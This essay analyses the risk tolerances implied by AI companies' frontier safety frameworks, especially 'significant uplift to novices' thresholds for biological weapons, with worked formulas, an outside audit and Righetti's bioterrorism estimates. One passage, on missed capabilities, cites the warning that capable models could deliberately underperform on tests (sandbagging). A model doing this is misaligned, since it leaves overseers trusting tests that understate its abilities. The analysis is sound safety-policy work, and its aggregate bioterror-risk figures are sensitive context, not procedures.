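Google DeepMind's biological threshold comes closest to being defined in terms of risk. A model reaches it if, in a set of reference scenarios, it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional "expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm is likelihood multiplied by severity, so this threshold, unlike OpenAI's or Anthropic's, depends on a probability.

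The phrase "severe scale" could describe either the attack or the expected harm, though. Suppose that "severe" starts at 1,000 deaths, and that a model adds a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people, which is one expected death a year. If the phrase describes the attack, this model is past the threshold, and so is a model that adds a chance of one in a million. If it describes the expected harm, a model would have to add 1,000 expected deaths a year to reach the threshold. The choice of reading changes the accepted risk at least a thousandfold.

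Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes and lists the threat scenarios that could produce them. It promises to stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" one of these scenarios and Meta cannot reduce the danger. A model could make an attack much more likely by saving the attackers months of work, yet not "uniquely enable" it if they had a slower way to learn the same things. Meta's lower levels, high and moderate, depend on the "level of uplift" a model provides, but the text that METR quotes includes no figure for this.

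xAI is a harder case to classify. METR counts it among the nine companies with capability thresholds and remarks on its heavy use of quantitative benchmarks. But the company's own description is of thresholds and metrics that it "may utilize", and it cut specific capability thresholds from its draft before publishing the final framework in August 2025. The numbers in a benchmark are also, like those in Anthropic's 2023 test, rates of success at tasks and not probabilities of harm.

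Microsoft ranks models at four levels, which it distinguishes in qualitative terms. A model is rated medium if it gives an existing expert "some assistance" with a known weapon, high if it gives a "meaningful uplift" to a person with a scientific education, and critical if it "significantly lowers the barriers" for a low-skilled person. Magic, a small developer of coding models, instead defines its threshold by an event in which a non-expert synthesises a viable pandemic agent with the model's help. G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, has a similar threshold for someone with only introductory biology experience. Amazon sets thresholds at capabilities that could cause "severe public safety risks". According to METR, the frameworks of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA contain no capability thresholds.

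### What "significant uplift to novices" allows

Most of the biological thresholds are versions of one idea, significant uplift to novices. To see how much risk that phrase permits, suppose researchers could run the ideal experiment Karnofsky described, in which one group of novices tries to make a weapon with a model's help and another tries without it. Suppose also that 2% succeed without a model, 3% succeed with one model, and 32% succeed with a more capable one. If a hundred such people tried, the first model would lead to one extra success and the second would lead to 30.

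A company could call a rise in the success rate from 2% to 3% significant because the number of successes went up by half, or insignificant because 97 people in a hundred still failed. A rule that defined "significant" as a 50% increase in successes would treat that rise like one from 60% to 90%, though the second means thirty times as many additional people succeed.

In statistics, a "significant" result is one that is unlikely to be due to chance. This definition doesn't set a fixed threshold either, because whether a result meets it depends on the size of the experiment. Researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 2% to 3% at the conventional level of significance, but only about 25 to detect the rise from 2% to 32%. A company that tested 30 people per group would almost certainly miss the smaller rise and would probably detect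 the larger one. Its budget for experiments would then determine its working threshold, even though nobody had chosen that threshold as an acceptable level of risk.

The frameworks also differ on who counts as a "novice". OpenAI means anyone with a basic *relevant* technical background. Anthropic's example is an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, which would include a software engineer with no laboratory experience. G42's novice has taken introductory biology. Meta refers to small cells of "low or moderate skill", and Google DeepMind describes attackers by their resources, so a well-trained biologist with little money might count. These differences affect how many people a threshold covers and how much the model can add for each of them. A biology graduate may need help with only the hardest steps, while an engineer may need help with every step and still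 fail.

The companies also define success at different points on the way to an attack. OpenAI counts creating the threat as success. Anthropic's threshold includes deploying the weapon, Microsoft's includes delivering it, and one of Meta's scenarios is met when a group can reliably carry out complex laboratory procedures. This choice can change the measured uplift even when the model and the danger stay the same. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of creating an agent from 10% to 40%, and one in thirty of those who create it manage to deploy it. The uplift is 30 percentage points at creation but only about one point at deployment, where the chance of success rises from about 0.3% to about 1.3%.

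The developers also use different comparison groups. OpenAI assumes unlimited access to the tools of 2021, and Google DeepMind assumes a world without generative AI. Anthropic uses the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline for novel weapons but gives no baseline for other weapons. Two careful evaluators could therefore test the same model against the same threshold wording and get results that differ by a factor of thirty or more, with both results correct.

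### An outside audit of twelve frameworks

SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, tried to measure how much the frameworks leave out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. Scores ranged from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment), and vague promises such as "we may consider" scored lower than firm ones. One researcher gave the first score, others checked it for consistency, and the team published its reasoning for all 780 scores.

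The median framework scored 18%. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%, followed by G42 (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). Cohere was last with 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so companies could make up much of the shortfall with methods already in use.

In Stelling and colleagues' assessment of companies' frameworks, the weakest area was analysing and evaluating risk, which includes setting a risk tolerance. A company that copied the best existing practice in this area would score only 39%, and every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Stelling and colleagues attribute this to subjective words such as "severe" and "acceptable", which the frameworks don't tie to measurable conditions, numerical or otherwise. They also found that no company publishes probability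 or severity scores for the paths to harm it has modelled. They argue that an unstated tolerance is hard for outsiders to examine, and that an explicit one would make it obvious when a company relaxed its standards.

The audit also found that nine of the twelve companies monitor between two and four kinds of risk, and that most don't explain why they left the others out. Cohere says it excludes nuclear and radiological weapons and self-replicating models because the research on how likely they are to cause harm is too immature. Almost every company scored zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified. Omitting a danger matters for accepted risk as much as setting a vague threshold does, because a developer with no threshold for a danger can release a model without asking how much of that danger it adds.

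In their audit, Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, so their scores would underrate a company with careful private practices and a terse public document, and overrate one that broke its promises. They cite xAI as an example of the latter because it released Grok 4 without the accompanying report on test results that its framework had led people to expect. They also scored whether a commitment exists, not whether it is any good, so a company could do well on setting thresholds and still set them too high to catch a dangerous model. The team published its reasoning, but the line between "partially" and "moderately" addressed is a matter of judgement.

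SaferAI also had an interest in the results. It helped to write G42's framework, which came third, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. The scoring standard comes from a 2025 paper led by Siméon Campos of SaferAI, who also co-wrote the audit, so the audit partly measures how far companies have adopted SaferAI's own view of good practice. AI Lab Watch, which rates companies' safety practices more broadly, ranked them in a different order, giving Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The finding about risk tolerance depends less on the rater than the rankings do, because anyone can check the thresholds for a limit on likelihood.

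The scores also predate the 2026 revisions. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, and note that version 3.0 appeared after their assessment closed. Version 3.0 might score higher on risk analysis, since it requires regular reports on the risk that remains after safeguards, but lower on firm commitments, since Anthropic now describes many of its plans as goals. OpenAI's 33% still applies to its current public framework.

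### The reply that the science is immature

Developers reply that nobody yet knows enough to be more exact. Microsoft says qualitative thresholds provide "important flexibility" while the understanding of AI risk is "nascent and evolving". Anthropic writes that it cannot specify in great detail in advance which tests will show that a model has reached a threshold or which safeguards will be enough. It concedes that this means one company's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's, and so it would prefer third parties to judge whether a developer's safety arguments are adequate. Stelling and colleagues themselves accept that low scores "may be natural" in a field much younger than aviation or nuclear power.

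The reply is persuasive about measurement. Koessler and colleagues also consider current estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the only basis for decisions. A numerical limit that nobody can check may give false comfort. Flexible wording also lets a company respond to dangers it didn't foresee, while a precise but badly chosen test might let a dangerous model pass.

It is a much weaker explanation for leaving out the tolerance altogether. The probability of an attack depends on facts that may take years to establish, but a company decides what probability it will accept each time it releases a model. The audit's basic criterion also accepts a qualitative tolerance, such as a scenario that the company commits to prevent, in place of a precise probability. The framework only has to present it clearly as the most risk the company will accept. Developers have already made a comparable decision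 about severity. OpenAI, for example, chose thousands of deaths as its floor without waiting for a science of AI catastrophes.

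## How a threshold fixes an amount of accepted risk

A company can refuse to name a probability of disaster and still let one through. Stelling and colleagues argue that developers who state no risk tolerance "implicitly define acceptable risk through their choice of mitigations", meaning their safeguards. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. A model just below a capability threshold adds some risk.
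2. The framework lets the developer release that model without the safeguards attached to the threshold.
3. A model past the threshold still carries residual risk after the developer applies those safeguards.
4. A developer that acts on a rule accepts the risk that the rule lets through.

If all four are true, every framework has an implicit risk tolerance, even if its developer never discussed a likelihood. The argument doesn't determine the size of that tolerance, which could be one chance in a billion per year or one in ten. Finding the size takes estimates of attackers, models and safeguards.

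### Models below the threshold

A developer could reply that its threshold is so low that models below it add almost no risk. Early language models had little knowledge of biology, so a developer that set its threshold just above their level would have accepted almost no added risk of an attack.

Even then, the developer has a risk tolerance. If it releases a model that adds a 1 in 50,000 chance per year of an attack that kills a million people, it has treated 20 expected deaths a year as tolerable, perhaps for good reasons.

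This reply doesn't work for most current frameworks anyway, because their thresholds are set above the lowest detectable level of help. Words such as "significant" and "meaningful" allow smaller amounts. A developer might argue instead that its model reduces risk on balance, for example by helping vaccine makers more than it helps attackers. That could be true, but the developer would have to estimate both effects to show it, and a threshold for help to attackers covers only one.

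The second premise is easier to defend, since a threshold that restricted the models below it would be a lower threshold. Koessler and colleagues class capability thresholds as "risk acceptance criteria", the conditions under which an organisation lets a risky activity go ahead. But a framework permits a release without requiring it. A developer may add filters to a model below the threshold or hold it back for other reasons, so its actual releases may carry less risk than its rule allows.

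### Models past the threshold

Deleting a dangerous model removes nearly all of its risk, but releasing it leaves some, and developers' safeguard standards allow for that. Stelling and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2025 standard for models that needed its third level of protection. It required that attackers with realistic resources be "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" information that "greatly increases" their ability to cause a catastrophe. A developer could meet that standard even if attackers occasionally obtained such information, or regularly obtained information that helped them moderately.

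None of the twelve companies in the audit set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a 1% limit on the rate at which users get past them. The residual risk therefore has no stated ceiling and can grow as models improve if the safeguards stay the same.

OpenAI's 2023 framework came closer to stating how much residual risk was acceptable. The company could continue developing a model that scored "high" after safeguards, but could not release it. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer give OpenAI some credit for stating what it would accept, but consider the level far too high. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation known for its pessimism about advanced AI, published the essay as the authors' own views.

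### Ignorance and acceptance

The fourth premise is the most open to dispute. If a landlord has never checked his building's boiler, and it has a one in 500 chance of exploding each year, his tenants live with that risk, but it would be odd to say that he had considered it and found it acceptable. A developer that never estimated its risk may likewise be unaware of the risk rather than willing to accept it.

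The objection is correct about the developer's state of mind. "Accepting a risk" can mean knowing its size and being willing to bear or impose it, or going ahead when the risk is there. The argument shows only that developers accept risk in the second sense, which is also what "implicit risk tolerance" means. A threshold alone doesn't show that a company's leaders would approve the resulting figure if they saw it.

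Ignorance of a risk is a weaker defence for an organisation whose job is to manage risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence in risk management standards, in which an organisation first sets criteria for how much risk is acceptable, then identifies its risks, analyses them and judges them against the criteria. A developer that never sets criteria still judges its risks whenever it decides on a release. If someone publishes a credible estimate of the risk and the company keeps its rule unchanged, it becomes much harder to argue that the company doesn't accept that risk.

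A different objection is that a threshold may only start a closer study. Google DeepMind takes this position on its thresholds for misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. It calls them exploratory and writes that "we do not associate them with explicit risk acceptance criteria". The accepted risk from models past such a threshold depends on the decision that follows the study. But models below it are never studied this way, so the threshold alone determines the accepted risk from them. That matters little if the developer sets the threshold very low, as an early filter, but much more if a model has to give novices "significant" help before anyone looks closely.

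### Inferring a preference from practice

People disagreed about inferences of this kind long before AI. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer how much risk society accepts from how much it already bore. Using a method called revealed preference, he compared the death rates of activities such as mining, driving and flying with their economic benefits, and assumed that the records showed lasting preferences. Otway and Cohen (1975) quote his main results in *Revealed Preferences*. The public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones, and the acceptable risk seemed to rise with about the cube of the benefit.

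Otway and Cohen then reworked Starr's data. Part of his evidence for the cube was that miners in more dangerous jobs earned more. But miners would get most of their pay even if the work were safe, so Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour as ordinary wages, and the relationship between risk and pay became roughly a straight line. For voluntary activities in general, the best fit was a power of 1.8 instead of Starr's 3. For involuntary ones it was about 6, after they left out natural hazards, which Starr had placed on the graph arbitrarily. Starr had also valued electricity at about $1,000 per person, while another plausible method gave about $100. Otway and Cohen concluded that the results were too sensitive to the assumptions, and noted that Starr had attached proper caveats.

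Their other main objection was that accident records show the actual risk, while people decide based on the risk they perceive, often with poor information. People may also put up with risks they dislike. When psychologists later asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, about 30 activities and technologies, the participants generally considered the existing risks too high.

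Inferring a tolerance from a safety framework is in some ways more reliable than Starr's inference. He had to find one preference behind the choices of millions of people, whereas a framework is a written rule that one company adopted on purpose. The rule is also in force now, so an analyst doesn't need to assume that past attitudes will last. However, Starr had records of deaths, but the analyst of a framework also has to estimate the risk.

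The executives who approved a "significant uplift" threshold may have imagined a smaller danger than it allows. An estimate of the risk the threshold implicitly accepts is therefore weak evidence of what the company would knowingly accept, though it is a good guide to the public's exposure if the inputs are right. The estimate is no evidence of what the public would accept, because the people at risk did not choose the threshold.

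### Calculating the accepted risk

A simple formula connects a threshold to a level of risk:

*added yearly probability ≈ attempts per year × rise in the chance of success per attempt × share of attempts that safeguards fail to stop*

*expected deaths per year ≈ added yearly probability × deaths per successful attack*

Uplift is the rise in an attack's chance of success, and its size depends on the baseline. All the inputs in the table are invented, including the million deaths from each successful attack. Real inputs for biological weapons have to come from experiments, records of past attacks and expert judgement.

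| Invented case | Attempts per year | Rise in success per attempt | Share not stopped | Added yearly probability | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model just below the threshold, no safeguards | 2 | 0.1 percentage points | 100% | 0.2% | 2,000 |
| Model past the threshold, safeguards stop 90% | 2 | 1 point | 10% | 0.2% | 2,000 |
| More capable model, same safeguards | 2 | 5 points | 10% | 1% | 10,000 |
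| Model past the threshold, released without safeguards by mistake | 2 | 1 point | 100% | 2% | 20,000 |

The first two cases carry the same risk, although the second model gives attackers ten times as much help. At 0.2% a year, the chance of at least one additional attack over ten years is about 2%. A developer with this threshold and these safeguards would accept that chance, even if its framework used only the word "significant" and gave no number. The third case shows why some frameworks have a second, higher threshold. If safeguards still stop 90% of attempts while the model's help increases fivefold, the accepted risk also increases fivefold.

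Capability tests inform only one of the factors, the rise in success. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes capability scores as inputs to a risk model, not its output.

The formula also works in reverse, so a developer can start from a risk threshold, as Koessler and colleagues advise. Suppose a company decides that its model may add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a very deadly attack, and expects two attempts a year and no safeguards. It would have to act once the model raised each attempt's chance of success by 0.005 percentage points, or one extra success in 20,000 attempts. No practical experiment with volunteers could detect so small a rise, so a company with a low tolerance for the risk of such attacks has to act on indirect evidence, well before an experiment shows any uplift.

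The formula can mislead because it gives a probability only when the product is small. With 100 attempts a year and a rise of five percentage points in the chance of success, the product is 5, which is the expected number of additional attacks per year.

The formula also holds the number of attempts fixed, but a helpful model may encourage people who would otherwise not have tried. Suppose the first model in the table raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2% and prompts a third attempt each year. The extra attempt adds 0.2 percentage points, which doubles the risk the model adds.

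The share that safeguards stop is the hardest of the three factors to interpret. A filter that blocks 90% of harmful requests can stop fewer than 90% of attackers, because an attacker can try again. Someone who tries 22 different wordings, each with an independent 10% chance of getting through, has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once, unless the developer notices and closes the account first.

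The remaining risk also depends on whom the safeguards stop. Suppose 20 people try to build a weapon, and the model raises the chance of success by 0.1 percentage points for 18 unskilled people and by 9.1 points for two skilled ones. The average increase is one point. Safeguards that stop the 18 unskilled people and not the two skilled ones prevent 90% of the attempts but only 9% of the added risk.

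### Missed capabilities and safety margins

The calculation so far assumes that the developer knows which side of the threshold a model is on, but tests can only show that a model has at least a certain ability. Collman and colleagues call it a dangerous mistake to treat test results as the upper limit of a model's ability. They also warn that highly capable models could deliberately underperform on tests (sandbagging). If so, tests would be least reliable after a large jump in ability, which is when the developer most needs them.

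Suppose there is a 10% chance that tests miss the dangerous capability of the second model in the table, and that the developer then releases it without the stronger safeguards. The added risk is 0.2% a year if the tests work and 2% if they don't, so the average is 0.38%. More than half of that comes from the 10% chance that the tests fail. If the developer strengthened its safeguards to stop 99% of attempts, the average would fall only to about 0.22%, because the model would still be released without those safeguards if the tests missed the capability.

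A safety margin reduces the damage from such errors. Stelling and colleagues say thresholds need one because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. Suppose a developer considers a one-point rise in an attempt's chance of success dangerous, and its tests sometimes understate the rise by a factor of ten. If it acts only when the tests show a one-point rise, a model that tests just below that level may really add almost ten points, or almost 20% yearly risk with two attempts a year. If it acts when the tests show 0.1 points, the same error allows a rise of at most one point, or 2% a year. When the tests are accurate, the margin lowers the greatest yearly risk the developer accepts without acting from 2% to 0.2%.

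A margin therefore reduces the implicit tolerance but doesn't eliminate it, and an error can still exceed the margin. A margin would also require the stronger safeguards for a model that really adds 0.2 points, even though the developer doesn't consider a rise of that size dangerous.

Margins in computing power, like the factor of six in Anthropic's 2023 policy, mainly protect against a model becoming more capable between tests. Converting such a margin into a level of risk would require knowing how quickly a model's help to attackers grows with computing power. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised new tests whenever effective computing power more than doubled. Collman and colleagues object that a smaller increase, such as 1.5 times, could take a model past a threshold.

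### The charge of unreasonable confidence

Collman and colleagues reviewed the versions available up to March 2025 of five frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They say a framework should estimate the chance that a developer fails to anticipate or detect a dangerous capability, or cannot protect against it, and the risk that remains after all safeguards. They found that no framework gave these estimates or described a process for producing them.

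As part of their case, Collman and colleagues correct the companies' wording. They insert "we believe" before Anthropic's claim that its second level of protection "is appropriate" for its current models, and they make similar corrections to Google DeepMind's and Meta's texts. The change matters because a rule for models that have reached a threshold applies, in practice, to models whose tests *suggest* they have. A company that ignores the difference is in effect assuming that its tests never miss anything.

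They also criticise how companies handle unforeseen dangers. Google DeepMind said it could derive its thresholds from the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm. But a model might help make a pathogen through deep knowledge of biology, an unusual ability to learn new skills, or good planning and delegation, and a developer that watches for one route may miss another.

Anthropic promised to make a compelling case that no threat left out of its policy posed a substantial risk. The same policy left out highly persuasive AI because Anthropic did not yet understand the danger well enough. Collman and colleagues note that the promise applies to each threat separately, not to all of them together. If a developer leaves out 20 kinds of attack, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year, it could fairly call each risk small, but the combined risk is about 2% a year.

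The formula has the same limitation, since it covers one kind of attack at a time. Raman and colleagues observe that risk models covering every possible scenario are extremely difficult to build, and recommend starting with a limited number of scenarios. An estimate built that way leaves out the others, so it will tend to understate the total risk.

Collman and colleagues want developers to put a number on the risks they have not foreseen, with statements such as "we estimate a 5% chance of catastrophe through pathways we have not anticipated." They want a number because a 20% chance of disaster has very different implications from a chance of 2% or 0.2%. They expect people to dispute any such figure, and regard that as one of its purposes. They think superintelligent AI would most likely end in disaster if anyone built it now, but someone who thinks that outcome very unlikely could still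 want to see the estimate.

It is less convincing to claim that companies implicitly assume any risk outside their frameworks is low enough to leave out. A company can omit a risk because it has no opinion about its size. The effect on the public is the same, but the charge of overconfidence needs evidence about what the company believes. The proposed remedy, an estimate for unforeseen pathways, also has a problem. The estimate would have almost no data behind it, so a developer could write 0.2% as easily as 20%, and outsiders would struggle to show that it was wrong. Anthropic has since introduced Risk Reports, but they answer only part of the criticism because they need not contain a number.

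### How wide the range is

Even for a known kind of attack, the inputs are very uncertain. For the second model in the table, the estimates are two attempts a year, a one-point rise in success and safeguards that miss 10% of attempts. If each estimate has a 90% chance of being within a factor of ten of the true value, the 90% ranges are one attempt every five years to 20 a year, a rise of 0.1 to ten points, and safeguards that miss 1% to 100% of attempts.

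If all three estimates were ten times too high, the true risk would be about two in a million per year. If all three were ten times too low, there would be about two additional attacks every year. All three are unlikely to be that far off in the same direction if their errors are independent. If each estimate also follows a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a scale of powers of ten, the combined range is the square root of the sum of the squares of the three ranges. Each range is one power of ten either way, so the combined range is √3, or about 1.73, powers of ten, which is a factor of about 54 either way. The central estimate of the added risk is then 0.2% a year, with a 90% range from about one in 27,000 to about one in ten.

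Expected deaths are even more uncertain, because the number of deaths per attack is a fourth uncertain factor. If it has the same tenfold range, the combined uncertainty is a factor of 100 in either direction, and the expected toll is between 20 and 200,000 deaths a year.

The average of such a range is much higher than its middle, because the high values raise it far more than the low values lower it. In this example the average is about 0.03 additional attacks a year, roughly 15 times the central estimate, even with the two percentages capped at 100%. A company with a limit of 1% a year would be within it on the central estimate but well over it on the average. A numerical tolerance is therefore incomplete until the company says whether it applies to the central estimate or the average.

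The assumption of independence is doubtful too. Touzet and colleagues say that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook how the probabilities of different events depend on one another. A model that helps more than expected may also attract more attempts, and the attackers best at getting round safeguards may also be the most likely to succeed. If the three errors always moved together, the range would be a factor of 1,000 either way instead of 54.

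Even with a range this wide, a developer that put its added risk below one in a million per year would have to explain which of the three estimates was far too high. Comparisons between thresholds are more reliable than absolute figures. Two thresholds for the same kind of attack involve the same would-be attackers and the same deaths per success, so the uncertainty about those factors cancels out. If a company moves its threshold from a rise of 0.1 points to a rise of one point and changes nothing else, it accepts about ten times as much risk from models below the threshold, whether there is one attempt every five years or 20 a year.

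## Estimating the risk accepted by biological weapons thresholds

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025), of the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates the yearly risk implied by a phrase such as "significant uplift to novices" for one kind of biological attack. In his main scenario, AI systems enable ten more in every hundred science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also help attackers to plan. The yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker then rises from 0.15% to about 1%. A developer that set its threshold at that level would accept an added risk of nearly 1% per year from a model just below it. Surveys of experts and skilled forecasters imply a lower added risk, about 0.2%, for a similar rise in success. The one randomised laboratory trial so far suggests that the models of mid-2025 were well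 short of that level of uplift.

### Righetti's six inputs

Righetti defines a lone attacker as one person, or a group of up to five, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. He defines an epidemic as an outbreak that causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. He focuses on epidemics caused by lone attackers because epidemics could kill more people than most other biological attacks, and because lone attackers are among the least able to succeed today, so AI has the most room to make a difference. This excludes states, non-contagious agents such as anthrax, and larger groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried and failed to make biological weapons. He therefore suggests treating his results as a lower bound on the total biological risk.

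His model multiplies six quantities:

*people with the means × share who could succeed in a laboratory × share who would overcome practical obstacles × share who try each year × chance that a release becomes an epidemic × deaths per epidemic*

The first four differ between groups of people. In the table, the figure before each arrow is his estimate without further AI progress, and the figure after it is his estimate in his AI scenario. "STEM" means science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

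| Input | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | STEM graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
| Would overcome practical obstacles | about 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try, per million capable people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

The other two inputs, which are the same for everyone, are a 20% chance that a released virus becomes an epidemic and an average of 2.5 million deaths if it does.

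Righetti has good data for the first row. He took American degree statistics, kept only people who could afford the equipment, and scaled the result to the world. His evidence for the laboratory row is much weaker. The views of the experts he interviewed ranged from thinking a biology PhD would struggle to reproduce a virus outside their own specialty to thinking most novices could manage with online resources. He settled on 1% for graduates after comparing an earlier expert estimate of 0–5% with a survey that implied about 1%.

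The 1% also accounts for people giving up. He estimates that only about 8% of those who put in a month's effort would persist for a year. Most of a graduate's current chance of success comes from this group, so an AI system would have to speed up the people who quit after three to six months to raise the overall rate much.

To estimate the chance of overcoming the practical obstacles, including police detection, he compared success rates in high-value heists, plots against American presidents and past attempts to obtain unconventional weapons. He then raised his estimate, reasoning that anyone who had mastered the laboratory work would be unusually capable.

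Righetti has the least evidence for the share of people who would attempt a biological attack. He counted about two past terrorists with STEM degrees in thirty years who might have switched to an epidemic weapon, or roughly 0.01 attempts per million people per year. He compared this with attempts to assassinate American presidents, at about 0.1 per million, and used a figure between the two, 0.03, for graduates. The specialists and forecasters he surveyed gave answers from 0.01 to 100 per million for the same group, and he thought some of them had misread the question.

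The 20% chance of an epidemic combines three judgements: a 40% chance that any known virus design could cause one, a 50% chance that the attacker picks a suitable design, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. These multiply to 16%, which he rounds up to 20%. He gives few details here because the reasoning could help an attacker. He bases his estimate of deaths on natural pandemics.

### The outputs and their loose ends

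Multiplying the central inputs for the case without AI gives about 100,000 capable people, a 0.8% yearly chance that one of them releases a virus, and a 0.16% chance of an epidemic. Righetti's own figures come from simulations that draw each input at random from its range 100,000 times.

| Output of the simulations | Without further AI progress | AI scenario, no safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| People capable of an attack | 89,000 | 981,000 |
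| Yearly chance of an epidemic (90% range) | 0.15% (0.02%–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15%–12.75%) |
| Deaths per year (90% range) | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |

He values the 12,000 additional deaths a year at about $100 billion.

These death tolls are the midpoints of the simulations, which are lower than the averages. Multiplying his central probabilities by 2.5 million deaths gives about 3,750 deaths a year without AI and 26,000 with it, and the true averages would be higher still. A company that set its tolerance in expected deaths would therefore have to count a model at the ten-point line as adding over 20,000 deaths a year rather than 12,000.

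Some of the published inputs also conflict. The tables label the third row as the share of people who would be "caught or stopped", but the calculation uses it as the share who get through. Righetti writes that he raised this share to 50% for graduates, but his tables have 26% in some places and 33% in another. Using 50% for both graduates and other people would put the AI scenario at nearly 2% a year. GovAI's web summary of *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives his conclusion as a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, but in the full report those figures are his reviewers' median estimates.

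The reviewers were six specialists and five superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. He paid them to spend about five hours each on their own estimates after reading his draft. Their median expected toll went from 2,000 deaths a year to 8,000. The agreement is some reassurance that he made no gross error, but people who have just read an estimate tend to stay near it.

### What makes up the increase

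The ten-point rise in graduates' success accounts for less than a third of the increase in risk. Righetti assumes that an AI system good enough to help graduates would also help biologists and people without degrees, and that more people would try once they knew their chances had improved. The following breakdown shows the effect of changing his central inputs one at a time.

| Change, applied in this order | Added yearly probability of an epidemic |
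|---|---|
| Graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.31 percentage points |
| Capable graduates become twice as likely to try | 0.34 points |
| Other people's success rises to 1% and they become twice as likely to try | 0.20 points |
| Biology PhDs' success doubles to 40% | 0.12 points |
| All changes together | 0.98 points |

Righetti's sensitivity tests agree with the first line. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year when he raises only the graduates' laboratory success to 10%, and below 33,000 when he raises only their willingness to one per million. They exceed 100,000 when he raises both. A threshold based on a laboratory experiment covers only laboratory success, because volunteers cannot show whether AI makes terrorism more attractive.

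His scenario also includes a planning test, in which a panel of judges appointed by the American national security community must rate AI-assisted attack plans as "satisfactory". Passing this test does not change his calculation, because he assumes that better planning help roughly offsets the lower average ability of the newly capable people, and so leaves the third row unchanged.

The breakdown also shows a weakness in thresholds that refer only to novices. Without AI, biology PhDs account for about three quarters of the risk in his model, although graduates outnumber them more than a hundred to one. An AI model that doubled the PhDs' success rate without helping novices would add about 1 in 800 to the annual risk, nearly doubling its present level, and could still stay below every "novice uplift" threshold.

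### The threshold read backwards

If a developer defines "significant uplift" as Righetti's ten-point rise, it could release a model that produces a 9.9-point rise without special safeguards. On his figures, that model would add about 0.9 percentage points, or one in 110, to the annual chance of an epidemic, and an expected 12,000 deaths a year at the midpoint. Over ten years, the chance of at least one additional epidemic would be about 9%. Using the reviewers' medians, the added risk is one in 200 per year. If AI helps only graduates and nobody becomes more motivated to try, it is about one in 320.

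Righetti compares the yearly damage in his scenario with the minimum that OpenAI counts as severe harm, and concludes that crossing the ten-point line would reach it. But every epidemic in his model kills more than 10,000 people, so each would exceed that minimum no matter how unlikely it was.

"Significant" could instead mean a tenth as much uplift, a rise from 1% to 2%. If only the graduates' laboratory success changes, a model just below this threshold adds about a one in 3,200 chance per year. If each of Righetti's other changes also occurs at a tenth of its size, the model adds about a one in 1,600 chance, or about 800 expected deaths a year at his ratio of deaths to probability. The lower threshold cuts the accepted risk by a factor of about 16, more than the tenfold cut in uplift, because gains in ability and willingness multiply.

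With a limit of one chance in 10,000 per year, and counting graduates' success alone, a company would have to act at a rise of about 0.3 percentage points. The size of experiment needed to detect each rise, at the conventional level of significance and with an 80% chance of success, grows very quickly:

| Rise in graduates' success | People needed per group | Added risk just below the line (graduates' success only) |
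|---|---|---|
| 1% to 11% | about 90 | 1 in 320 per year |
| 1% to 2% | about 2,300 | 1 in 3,200 per year |
| 1% to 1.3% | about 20,000 | about 1 in 10,000 per year |

A trial with even ninety volunteers per group, each working for three months, would be large and expensive, so a developer that waits for experimental proof will in practice adopt something near the first line.

Righetti's second scenario adds an AI system that helps discover new viruses. The yearly probability of an epidemic rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000, because he assumes that such epidemics would kill four times as many people on average. A limit on that probability alone would barely reflect the increase in expected deaths.

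### Forecasts by experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* uses survey forecasts rather than a model of attackers. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. The respondents then gave the probability again, assuming that AI had shown one of thirteen capabilities by early 2026. Righetti used answers from this survey for several of his inputs.

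The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what has gone wrong in virology experiments. It rose by a similar amount for some other capabilities, and superforecasters gave similar estimates. A developer whose threshold lay just above that test score would be accepting up to 1.2 percentage points of additional risk a year. The full 1.2 points would mean at least 1,200 additional expected deaths a year.

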